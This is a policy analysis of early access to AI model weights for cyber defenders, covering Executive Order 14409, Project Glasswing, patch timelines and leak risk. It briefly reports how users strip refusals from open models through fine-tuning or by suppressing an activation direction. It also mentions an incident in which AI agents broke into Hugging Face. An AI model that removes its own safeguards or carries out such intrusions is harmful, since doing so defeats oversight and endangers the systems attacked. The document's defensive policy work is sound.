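# Choosing which defenders receive AI model weights before public release

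## What early access to model weights is, and what US policy provides

A developer that plans to release an AI model can first let selected organizations use it, so that they can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers get the same model. The practice became widely known in April 2026, when Anthropic, a US developer, reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic offered the model early to a small group of trusted organizations under the name Project Glasswing, as Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recounts. Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for shaping who can use cyber-capable AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* describes the aim as giving defenders time to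 prepare.

Mythos Preview was a closed model, which Anthropic kept on servers under its control. Choosing early recipients is harder for developers who publish models for anyone to download. The candidates include federal agencies, infrastructure operators such as hospitals and utilities, the companies that write their software, the centers through which organizations in a sector share warnings, and allied governments. Adding a recipient may get more flaws fixed, but it also adds a place from which the model can leak before release.

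### Why publication is final

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. "Open source" is a stricter term. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. The early access window is the stretch of days between the first selected recipient's access and public release.

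A developer cannot recall weights once they are public. It can remove the file from Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models, but people who already have a copy can share it. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

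Access to a closed model can be withdrawn after release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to them. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic on security before the models came back. This would have been impossible if the weights had already been on thousands of private disks, so a developer that ends the early-access window too soon can restrict access again only if the model is closed.

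Users can also remove a model's safeguards once they have downloaded it. Some safeguards are filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a person who runs the model at home can leave them out. Refusals are part of the weights, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples at a small fraction of the original cost. Thinking Machines, a US developer of open-weight models, cites research that removed refusals by suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity. People who share such models online call them "abliterated", and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under that word in October 2026.

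Users also trick closed models into answering forbidden requests, but the developer can see the misuse, ban the account and fix the weakness. With open weights, it is sensible to assume that attackers will have the model without its refusals. Thinking Machines assumed this before it released its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned variants to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its tests for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The variants gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models already gave. However, the developer ran these tests itself, on models it places below the frontier, and a stronger model might not pass as easily.

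### What a recipient may get, and what for

The fullest form of early access is access to the model's weights. The recipient can run the model alongside its own systems, keep sensitive data in-house, and fine-tune the model as it likes, but it can also copy the weights.

Hosted access leaves the weights on servers that the developer or a trusted host controls. The recipient sends requests and receives answers, while the provider can log usage, keep filters running and cut off an account. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker that also lets customers fine-tune a model without holding its weights. Hosting is useful even for a model that everyone will soon be able to download, because the developer can postpone publication if recipients find more flaws than they can repair in time, which is no longer possible once the weights have leaked.

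Hosting can hinder defenders, though. CBS News reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's investigators turned to open-weight models because the guardrails on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable blocked their reverse engineering as a suspected attack. A host could relax its filters for vetted recipients. If it doesn't, early access may fail at the tasks defenders want it for.

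The most limited form of early access is a briefing, in which the developer describes what the model can do but doesn't provide the model itself. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 began with something close to this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the government before launch. An agency can learn from a briefing that it needs to patch faster, but not which lines of code to patch.

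The purpose of early access matters as much as its form. Testers study the model and report to whoever decides on its release, while defenders use it to find and fix flaws in their own code and networks. Thinking Machines has already given four outside organizations early access to its open-weight model Inkling for testing, including FAR.AI for weapons and cyber risks and Apollo Research for deceptive behavior. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also focuses on testing when it rates audits with full access to the model among the most important techniques for managing open-weight risk.

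Testing a model requires far fewer recipients than repairing the flaws it could find. A few expert testers can judge the model on everybody's behalf, but the flaws are spread across thousands of separate products and networks, and somebody has to repair each of them.

### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 3, which deals with early access, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Cyber ability is the only test in the order's text, which does not distinguish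 between open and closed models.

Under the framework in Section 3(b), a developer may ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. The developer may also give the federal government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to select those partners. Their early access should "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure."

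The order gives the federal government a head start of at most 30 days over trusted partners. Press reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, as do Forlini and King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The difference matters to every defender outside the federal government, because the order doesn't set how long trusted partners get access before the public does. A developer could comply with the order and give a water utility a single day of early access.

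The order also does not specify whether "access" means the weights or a hosted service. It gives no purpose for the federal access period, so agencies might test the model, use it to defend their own networks, or do both. The clause on federal access sets conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, but the clause on trusted partners does not list similar conditions.

Section 2(c)(iii) of the order instructs CISA to issue directives and guidance that ease access to cybersecurity tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models", for agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities." The clause doesn't mention access before release, so it would still cover a rural hospital that first gets such a model a year after launch. It is a weak commitment to help, and it doesn't make the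 hospital a trusted partner.

Section 2(d) may matter more to such a hospital. It directs the Treasury, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer. The clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning for flaws so that participants don't interfere with one another, confirm what they find, set priorities for remediation (the process of getting from a confirmed flaw to a fix installed on the affected systems), and coordinate the distribution of patches. An organization without early access could still benefit by installing patches that others' access made possible. This would also work for open-weight models, because a patch closes a flaw regardless of which kind of model found it.

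Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, including for their "publication". Under Section 5(c), the order creates no enforceable rights, so an operator that the developer and the government do not select cannot use the order to demand early access.

The order's text gives no support for compulsion, but the arrangement may be less voluntary in practice. The export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days after the order. On June 26, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, then released it broadly on July 9. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. A developer that had just watched a competitor lose its market might not have felt free to refuse. The government would have such leverage over an open-weight developer only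 until the developer published the weights.

### The August framework and its exclusion of open models

An official confirmed to CBS News that the framework required by Section 3 is complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but it is not public. On August 4, 2026, the White House went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The most detailed account, Axios' *Scoop*, relies on unnamed people with knowledge of those meetings.

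By Axios' account, a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, separately reported the exemption. The order had made cyber ability the only criterion. Under the framework, a model could exceed the NSA's threshold and still not be covered because its developer plans to publish the weights. Every model is closed until its release, and Axios' account doesn't make clear how officials would classify one with an announced open release, though exclusion seems the natural reading.

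For the models it covers, the framework limits which employees may use them during the 30-day review and requires high-security storage and detailed logs. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product. That would suit defenders, who want to search with roughly the tool that attackers will have. But Axios found it unclear which trusted partners would get early access, or whether any foreign government could be one.

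The exclusion may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal article published on August 5, that officials had told industry representatives they were considering whether to include open-weight models in the framework. Her sources, also anonymous, agreed that it exempted open models for now.

Four months later there was no public sign that officials had done it. The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the framework covered among the things outsiders could not establish. The administration's later steps concerned a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which six companies signed on September 29, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).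 As listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the milestones that officials and signatories agreed on December 3 cover auditors, board committees and monitoring, but not early access for defenders.

There is also political pressure against inclusion. A White House official told Reuters on November 24 that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight models, according to *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* in The Straits Times. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress on December 2 to preserve access to these models.

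*Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes a technical argument for the exemption, which is that a federal test of an open model could be out of date within days. Because users do modify such models, this is a reasonable objection to testing, but it is a much weaker objection to a defensive window. If a hospital's software supplier repairs a flaw during the window, that flaw stays repaired after somebody modifies the model, although the modified version may find other flaws.

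### Who has proposed a window for open weights

The US government has no scheme in force that gives defenders early access to open-weight models. There are only proposals, and the closest to such a scheme comes from a developer.

Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages, giving defenders early access to a hosted model but not to its weights. Defenders would first use the model to find weaknesses and patch their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it to build tools that detect and block attacks, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internals. The public would next get monitored access, and the company would publish the weights only if evidence from the earlier stages supported doing so.

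Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify each step of its plan or what criteria it would use to admit defenders, though it promises a fuller framework later. Outside defenders have no commitment they could hold the company to. The company also sells hosted fine-tuning, so the plan's middle stages suit its business, though that doesn't make the plan wrong.

Older proposals for staged release had other aims. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to observe the model's effects, and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. It had no list of defenders who would prepare patches during the delay. NTIA mentioned in 2024 that a developer could give weights to vetted researchers and withhold them from the public. Özcan and colleagues want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety. These ideas help a developer decide whether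 to publish, but offer less guidance on who should get the model first and what those recipients should fix with it.

The proposals in Congress concern government access. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. According to King & Spalding's analysis, they would have to provide the weights, the configuration files and the software needed to run the model. The NSA would share guidance but could not block the release, and a developer that withheld access would face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The bill applies to any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, which could well include open-weight models, although King & Spalding do not discuss this.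 An earlier bill explicitly covers open-source releases. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would ban developers from deploying models, including by open-source release, if they fail to comply with a federal evaluation program, which could demand their weights.

Neither bill is law. King & Spalding judged Warner's unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends, and bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, Warner's party, will then control both chambers. A new version of his bill may therefore have better prospects.

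Outside government, Anthropic has also called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, in a July 2026 statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving US developers antitrust protection for cooperating on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations. Defenders would then at least know how long they have before a release. But the institute also describes Chinese laboratories as the world's default source of open weights, and defenders would get no head start on those laboratories' models if only American developers observed a window before release.

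## How early access prevents attacks, and when it adds little

Early access to a model prevents an attack only if somebody installs a fix before an attacker can use the flaw. Somebody first has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write the fix, and distribute it. AI models have sped up finding flaws far more than the steps that follow. A defender can therefore find hundreds of flaws during the early access window and still have most of them unfixed when the weights come out.

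### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A flaw in wolfSSL shows how different people carry out the steps. wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library that programmers build into their products to secure connections, and billions of devices use it. Claude Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that these devices use to recognize genuine websites. It also wrote an exploit, or working attack code, that an attacker could have used to run a fake bank site that looked perfectly legitimate, according to Anthropic's May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

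Anybody with a capable model and a copy of the source code can look for vulnerabilities, and everybody has access to the source code of open-source software. The supplier of a commercial program is better placed to find them than outsiders, who usually have the finished program but not its source code.

Validation means reproducing the flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it, and judging how much damage it would do. The finder can do this or leave it to the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after an open-source project. Anthropic brought in six outside security firms to do most of the validation for the open-source flaws its models found.

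Only the maintainers can put a fix into the official version, and they have to make sure it doesn't break the products that depend on their code. Outsiders can suggest a fix, and in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to include a candidate patch where its tools have produced one.

The wolfSSL flaw now has a patch, but the patch alone doesn't protect the devices. Each manufacturer that built the library into a product has to adopt the new version and send out its own update, and then the device's owner has to install it. In the meantime, attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out the flaw. Anthropic holds back the technical details for 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to install it. It will shorten this to 30 days in January 2027, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability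 disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

A water utility depends on others to fix the software it buys. If it found the wolfSSL flaw itself, it could only report the flaw, disconnect the affected device and wait for a patch to install. A maintainer's single fix can reach every product that contains the code, which is the main reason to put suppliers and maintainers on the list. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it cited a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, and several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. The maintainers have patched all of them.

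Only operators can fix some flaws, such as errors in their own scripts, connections that the systems' makers never planned, and default passwords left in place. A model can search for these flaws too, but each repair protects only one organization and the people who depend on it.

### A simple measure of benefit

The defensive benefit of adding a recipient is roughly the product of three quantities:

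benefit = flaws the recipient can fix × extra share fixed within the window × expected harm per unfixed flaw

A flaw counts as fixed once users have installed the fix. The extra share is the share of flaws fixed with early access minus the share the recipient would have fixed in the same days with models it could already use. Expected harm is the chance that attackers exploit a flaw after release, multiplied by the losses of everyone the flaw exposes.

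All the numbers in the following example are invented.

| | Browser maker | Single utility |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws it can fix | 200 | 10 |
| Share fixed with models already available | 40% | 30% |
| Share fixed with early access | 70% | 50% |
| Extra share | 30% | 20% |
| Expected harm per unfixed flaw | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Benefit | $30 million | $400,000 |

The browser maker's benefit is 75 times the utility's, mostly because it can fix more flaws. But the result also depends on the other two quantities. If the browser maker could already fix 68 percent of its flaws with an existing model, early access would add four fixes instead of 60, and the benefit would fall to $2 million. If each of the utility's flaws could cut off a city's water, at an expected harm of $20 million, the utility's benefit would be $40 million, more than the browser maker's. So suppliers shouldn't automatically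 get access first. Whoever decides the order has to check what suppliers can already do and how much harm an operator's failure would cause.

The formula also treats each flaw as separate. An attacker who needs only one way in may switch to another flaw, which would make the first few fixes worth less than the formula implies and the last few worth more. The formula also leaves out the added risk of a leak, which would have to be subtracted.

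### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing is the largest trial so far of giving defenders a model early. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, with about 50 partners whose software much of the internet depends on. By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own code. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

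Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired. It said that details would put users at risk until patches were widely installed. This is a normal precaution, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, saying that the company was asking people to trust it.

The record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities its models have found in it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves the May figures for reports and patches.

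| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Work piled up at every step after discovery. By November the outside firms had reviewed only about one candidate in six. They had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of the flaws they had checked had reached maintainers. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws were still waiting because of limited capacity. Maintainers were overloaded too, and in the spring some had asked Anthropic to slow its reports so they had time to write patches.

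Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. This reduces the backlog at the security firms but leaves the maintainers to do the checking. In October the company also introduced OSS Scanner, which lets a project request a scan and sort the results itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 of the scanner's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The outside firms, by contrast, confirmed 94 percent of the reports they reviewed. One project's results aren't enough to judge the scanner, but maintainers who get no help sorting the results may spend much of the early-access period on false alarms.

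VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has tracked the project independently and is much less impressed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings one by one, against the 629 on the dashboard. It also reported that Anthropic had added just 15 fixes to the ledger since September. That figure probably understates progress. An earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gave a dashboard total of 421 patched flaws in September, so the dashboard rose by about 200 over the same two months. Nobody outside Anthropic can say which count is more accurate, but on either one, most of the flaws that maintainers had been told about were still open.

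Companies that repair their own code have patched faster than open-source projects. In May Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, and customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to these companies fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outside. That supports giving access to suppliers with paid engineers, and it suggests that maintainers need money and reviewers along with the model. However, the customers patched these vulnerabilities without early access, using Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale.

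Glasswing's totals apply only partly to open weights. What people learned about writing and installing patches still applies, but Glasswing's partners never worked toward a date on which every attacker would have the same model, because Anthropic could postpone a wider release of Mythos Preview for as long as it liked. The May figures are closer to what a short window might achieve, since they come 45 days after launch, although Anthropic had begun scanning open-source projects before that.

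### How much repair fits into a window

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because this figure presumably covers only patched flaws, and 455 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by then had no patch. Even at two weeks, a supplier that found a flaw on the first day of a 14-day window would publish the patch on the day the weights came out, leaving users no time to install it before then. A 30-day window would leave about two weeks to distribute and install the patch. That may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but small utilities often take far longer to install patches.

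Disclosure deadlines also suggest how much time suppliers need. Someone who reports a flaw privately usually sets a date after which they will publish the details, whether or not the flaw is fixed. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Project Zero will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. For reports it makes from January 1, 2027, Anthropic will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others.

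Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. Models can now help write fixes, and a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it will not stay secret for 90 days. The company makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. In these cases, it will agree on a timetable with the vendor.

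The strictest disclosure deadlines are moving toward 30 days, but a 30-day window for an open-weight model would be harder to meet. Each reported flaw has its own disclosure deadline, and Anthropic tries to agree with maintainers on a pace they can sustain before it sends them many reports. Publishing weights sets a single deadline for every flaw the model can find, including those nobody has looked for yet. The developer also can't give power plants more time without postponing the release for everybody.

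The Chinese developer Z.ai has already tried something close to an early-access window. On August 14, 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners could use it in controlled environments in the meantime, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. By then, Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used the model to identify 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. The company had made 53 of them public and kept 2,383 under embargo, according to news.baeke.info (2026), which normally means details stay secret until there is a fix.

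The maintainers of 269 projects probably did not fix most of these in two weeks, given how slowly open-source projects got through Anthropic's reports. Repair may not have been the main purpose anyway. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the two weeks as a safety evaluation with vetted partners, after which Z.ai released the weights for anyone to download. This early-access period is the closest precedent for open weights, and it looks more like a testing period with some defensive work alongside.

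### When defenders already have something stronger

There is a good argument that early access to an open-weight model adds almost nothing. The best closed models have usually been months ahead of the best open ones, so a defender who subscribes to a closed model would already have a better tool than the open model it is waiting for. The extra share in the formula would then be close to zero.

In July 2026 UK AISI compared two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and reverse engineering. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had found that open-weight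 models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber ability level with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI and UK AISI then jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models.

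AISI describes the lag as time in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare. On this view, the real head start over an open-weight model begins when a comparable closed model appears, and it lasts much longer than a 14-day or 30-day window. Anthropic presents Glasswing this way. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue that the project gave defenders a head start before models of similar ability, including GLM-5.3, arrived. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Glasswing began. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying that its restricted release was worthwhile, but the order of events is not in dispute. For a Glasswing partner that had searched its code with Mythos Preview since April, two more weeks with GLM-5.3 could hardly have added many fixes.

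The objection is weaker for defenders who were never in Glasswing. A maintainer without access to Mythos Preview could not use it to prepare, however far ahead of the open models it was. The formula counts the best model that the recipient can use for this work, under the filters that apply to it. Early access to open weights is therefore worth most to capable suppliers and maintainers whom the closed developers left out, and a developer that copied Anthropic's list of partners would choose the organizations that need it least.

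How much those outsiders lacked is disputed. Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that Aisle, a security company with a competing product, claimed to have beaten it in several tests. But Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. This is the closest the episode comes to a measurement of the extra capability Mythos provided, but the comparison wasn't controlled. The Firefox team may have searched harder the second time, or searched different code.

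Some of the flaws an early recipient finds would have been fixed anyway. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November, VulnCheck had counted more than 1,600 findings in the ledger that Anthropic had marked as duplicates. VulnCheck took this as a sign that other people find flaws first when reports wait too long, though some of the duplicates may only be repeats among Anthropic's own findings. Still, if different models increasingly find the same bugs, as Anthropic believes, early access will add a smaller share of findings for any defender who already has a good model.

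No one can count on the lag between closed and open models, either. AISI warned that its July results did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jump in closed ones, and GLM-5.3 was released within weeks. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's cyber ability grew faster than expected during the later stages of training. At launch, the model still trailed the newest closed models, scoring 54 percent on a test of writing exploits, compared with 78 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

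A developer can test whether its unreleased model finds flaws that a candidate recipient's current tools miss by running both on the same sample of code and comparing the confirmed flaws. If the model finds almost nothing new, early access needs a justification other than finding flaws.

### What early access can add besides new flaws

Defenders can learn what attackers are about to run even from a weaker model. Most attackers will not have the best closed model with its safeguards off, but all of them can download an open one, remove its refusals and run it without a provider monitoring them. For this reason, Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run open models could change criminal hacking more than Mythos does. Open models are also cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost of one long run on its simulated network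 at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Knowing which flaws a model can find helps a supplier with a backlog decide what to fix first. Suppose a supplier knows of 500 unfixed flaws and can repair 50 before the weights are released. If it runs the model on its code and the model finds 60 of the 500, other people using the model are likely to find those 60 next. The supplier can start with them, so early access helps even if it reveals no new flaws. The model's severity ratings would be a poorer guide. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way.

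Defenders can also tune their detection. A security team could let the model attack a copy of its network, record the patterns the attempts leave in the logs, and write rules that raise an alarm when those patterns reappear. This works with hosted access if the host lets the model attack. No published results from Glasswing or from Z.ai's two weeks show how well it works, and the rules would probably become outdated sooner than a patch would, because users can retrain an open model to behave differently.

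The third use is private work on material that hosted models refuse to process or that defenders must keep on their own systems. Hugging Face's investigators had both problems in July 2026, when hosted models' guardrails blocked their requests. They needed to submit large logs full of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the servers that the intruder had used to control its tools. The guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker," according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

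The investigators then moved the analysis to GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. Using AI, they finished in hours what would normally have taken days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the logs left the company. According to Fortune (2026), this choice drew even more attention than the news of the attack. Hugging Face, quoted in SC Media, advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends that teams also test any hosted model on real malicious files to learn what it refuses before an emergency.

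The case is strong evidence that open weights help defenders, but weak evidence that an early access window does. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released to everyone a month earlier. A team with early access could have vetted the model before its release and been ready sooner. But a team waiting for the next open model can usually use the last one, as it could have used GLM-5.2 while Z.ai held back GLM-5.3. Defenders also need the weights themselves to keep their data entirely in-house. Z.ai's partners and the defenders in Thinking Machines' plan get hosted access instead, so they can't do this until the weights are published, when everyone else can too.

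### What the delay costs everybody else

An early-access window keeps the weights from most defenders, as well as from attackers, for a few weeks. The wider argument about openness was already public in July 2026, when a coalition supporting open models published a letter and Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied by calling for mandatory tests. Testing open and closed models under one rule would treat developers alike, but the effect on outsiders would differ. Delaying a closed model affects its future customers, while delaying open weights also affects teams that can't pay for a closed model, can't pass a provider's vetting, or aren't allowed to send their data to one.

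Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, when announcing GLM-5.3, argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed-model companies. The argument is odd because Z.ai was limiting its own model to selected partners at the time, although the limit lasted only two weeks.

The same calculation can include the cost of delaying public release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 small teams outside the list would each have used two weeks with the model to prevent $5,000 of harm from attackers who rely on other tools. The delay then costs $10 million. The browser maker's $30 million benefit would justify that cost, but the $2 million that remained when it already had a good model would not, nor would the utility's $400,000.

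Whether the delay protects anyone depends on what attackers can already get. If the new model is the first open one at its level, every week of delay keeps that level of ability from most attackers. If a comparable model is already available for download, the delay only withholds a tool from defenders without early access.

There is little evidence on how much attackers gain. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. Both facts suggest that the average unfixed flaw does less harm than the warnings imply. But a month is short, and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker ran on private machines. Anthropic also keeps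 its findings secret while maintainers work on them, so the low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence of what happens once attackers can search for themselves.

Defenders without early access benefit only if the recipients' work reaches them, as a supplier's patch does. A bank that uses early access to repair its own network may be well worth protecting, but those repairs don't help small teams without access unless the bank shares what it learned.

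## How the risk of a leak grows with the list of recipients

Every recipient that holds the weights during the early access window could leak them, through a dishonest employee, a careless one or an intruder. A single leak can end the window for everyone, because a copy works as well as the original and the developer cannot recall it. Someone who posts the copy on a file-sharing network makes it available to criminals and foreign intelligence services at once.

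Some thieves, such as an intelligence service, would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might finish the early-access period without knowing that an attacker already had the model. A public leak gives the model to many more people, but the developer finds out about it. The developer's best response may then be to publish the weights immediately, since defenders not on the list would otherwise be almost the only people without them.

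A large model's size gives only slight protection against someone running it after a leak. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has about a trillion parameters, or weights. All the examples in its documentation run it on eight graphics processors, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Few hobbyists own such a machine, but a criminal group can rent one.

### The chance of at least one leak

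Suppose each recipient has the same chance *p* of leaking the weights during the window, and that one recipient's leak doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that a given recipient keeps the weights safe is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* recipients do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. So:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each recipient independently has a probability *p* of 0.5 percent of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 4.9 percent for 10 recipients, 22 percent for 50 and 63 percent for 200. A list can therefore be likely to leak even when each recipient on it looks very safe alone.

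The 0.5 percent is invented, and there are too few public cases to replace it with a measured figure. The real chance would also differ between recipients. If 49 careful organizations each have a 0.1 percent chance of a leak, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 4.8 percent. Adding one careless organization with a 5 percent chance raises the total to 9.5 percent, so that organization adds about as much risk as the other 49 combined. A developer that only limits the number of recipients would overlook this difference.

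For any one organization, *p* also rises with the number of employees who can reach the file and the number of days they have access, so a bank that gives five engineers access for a week is a smaller risk than the same bank giving 500 engineers access for a month.

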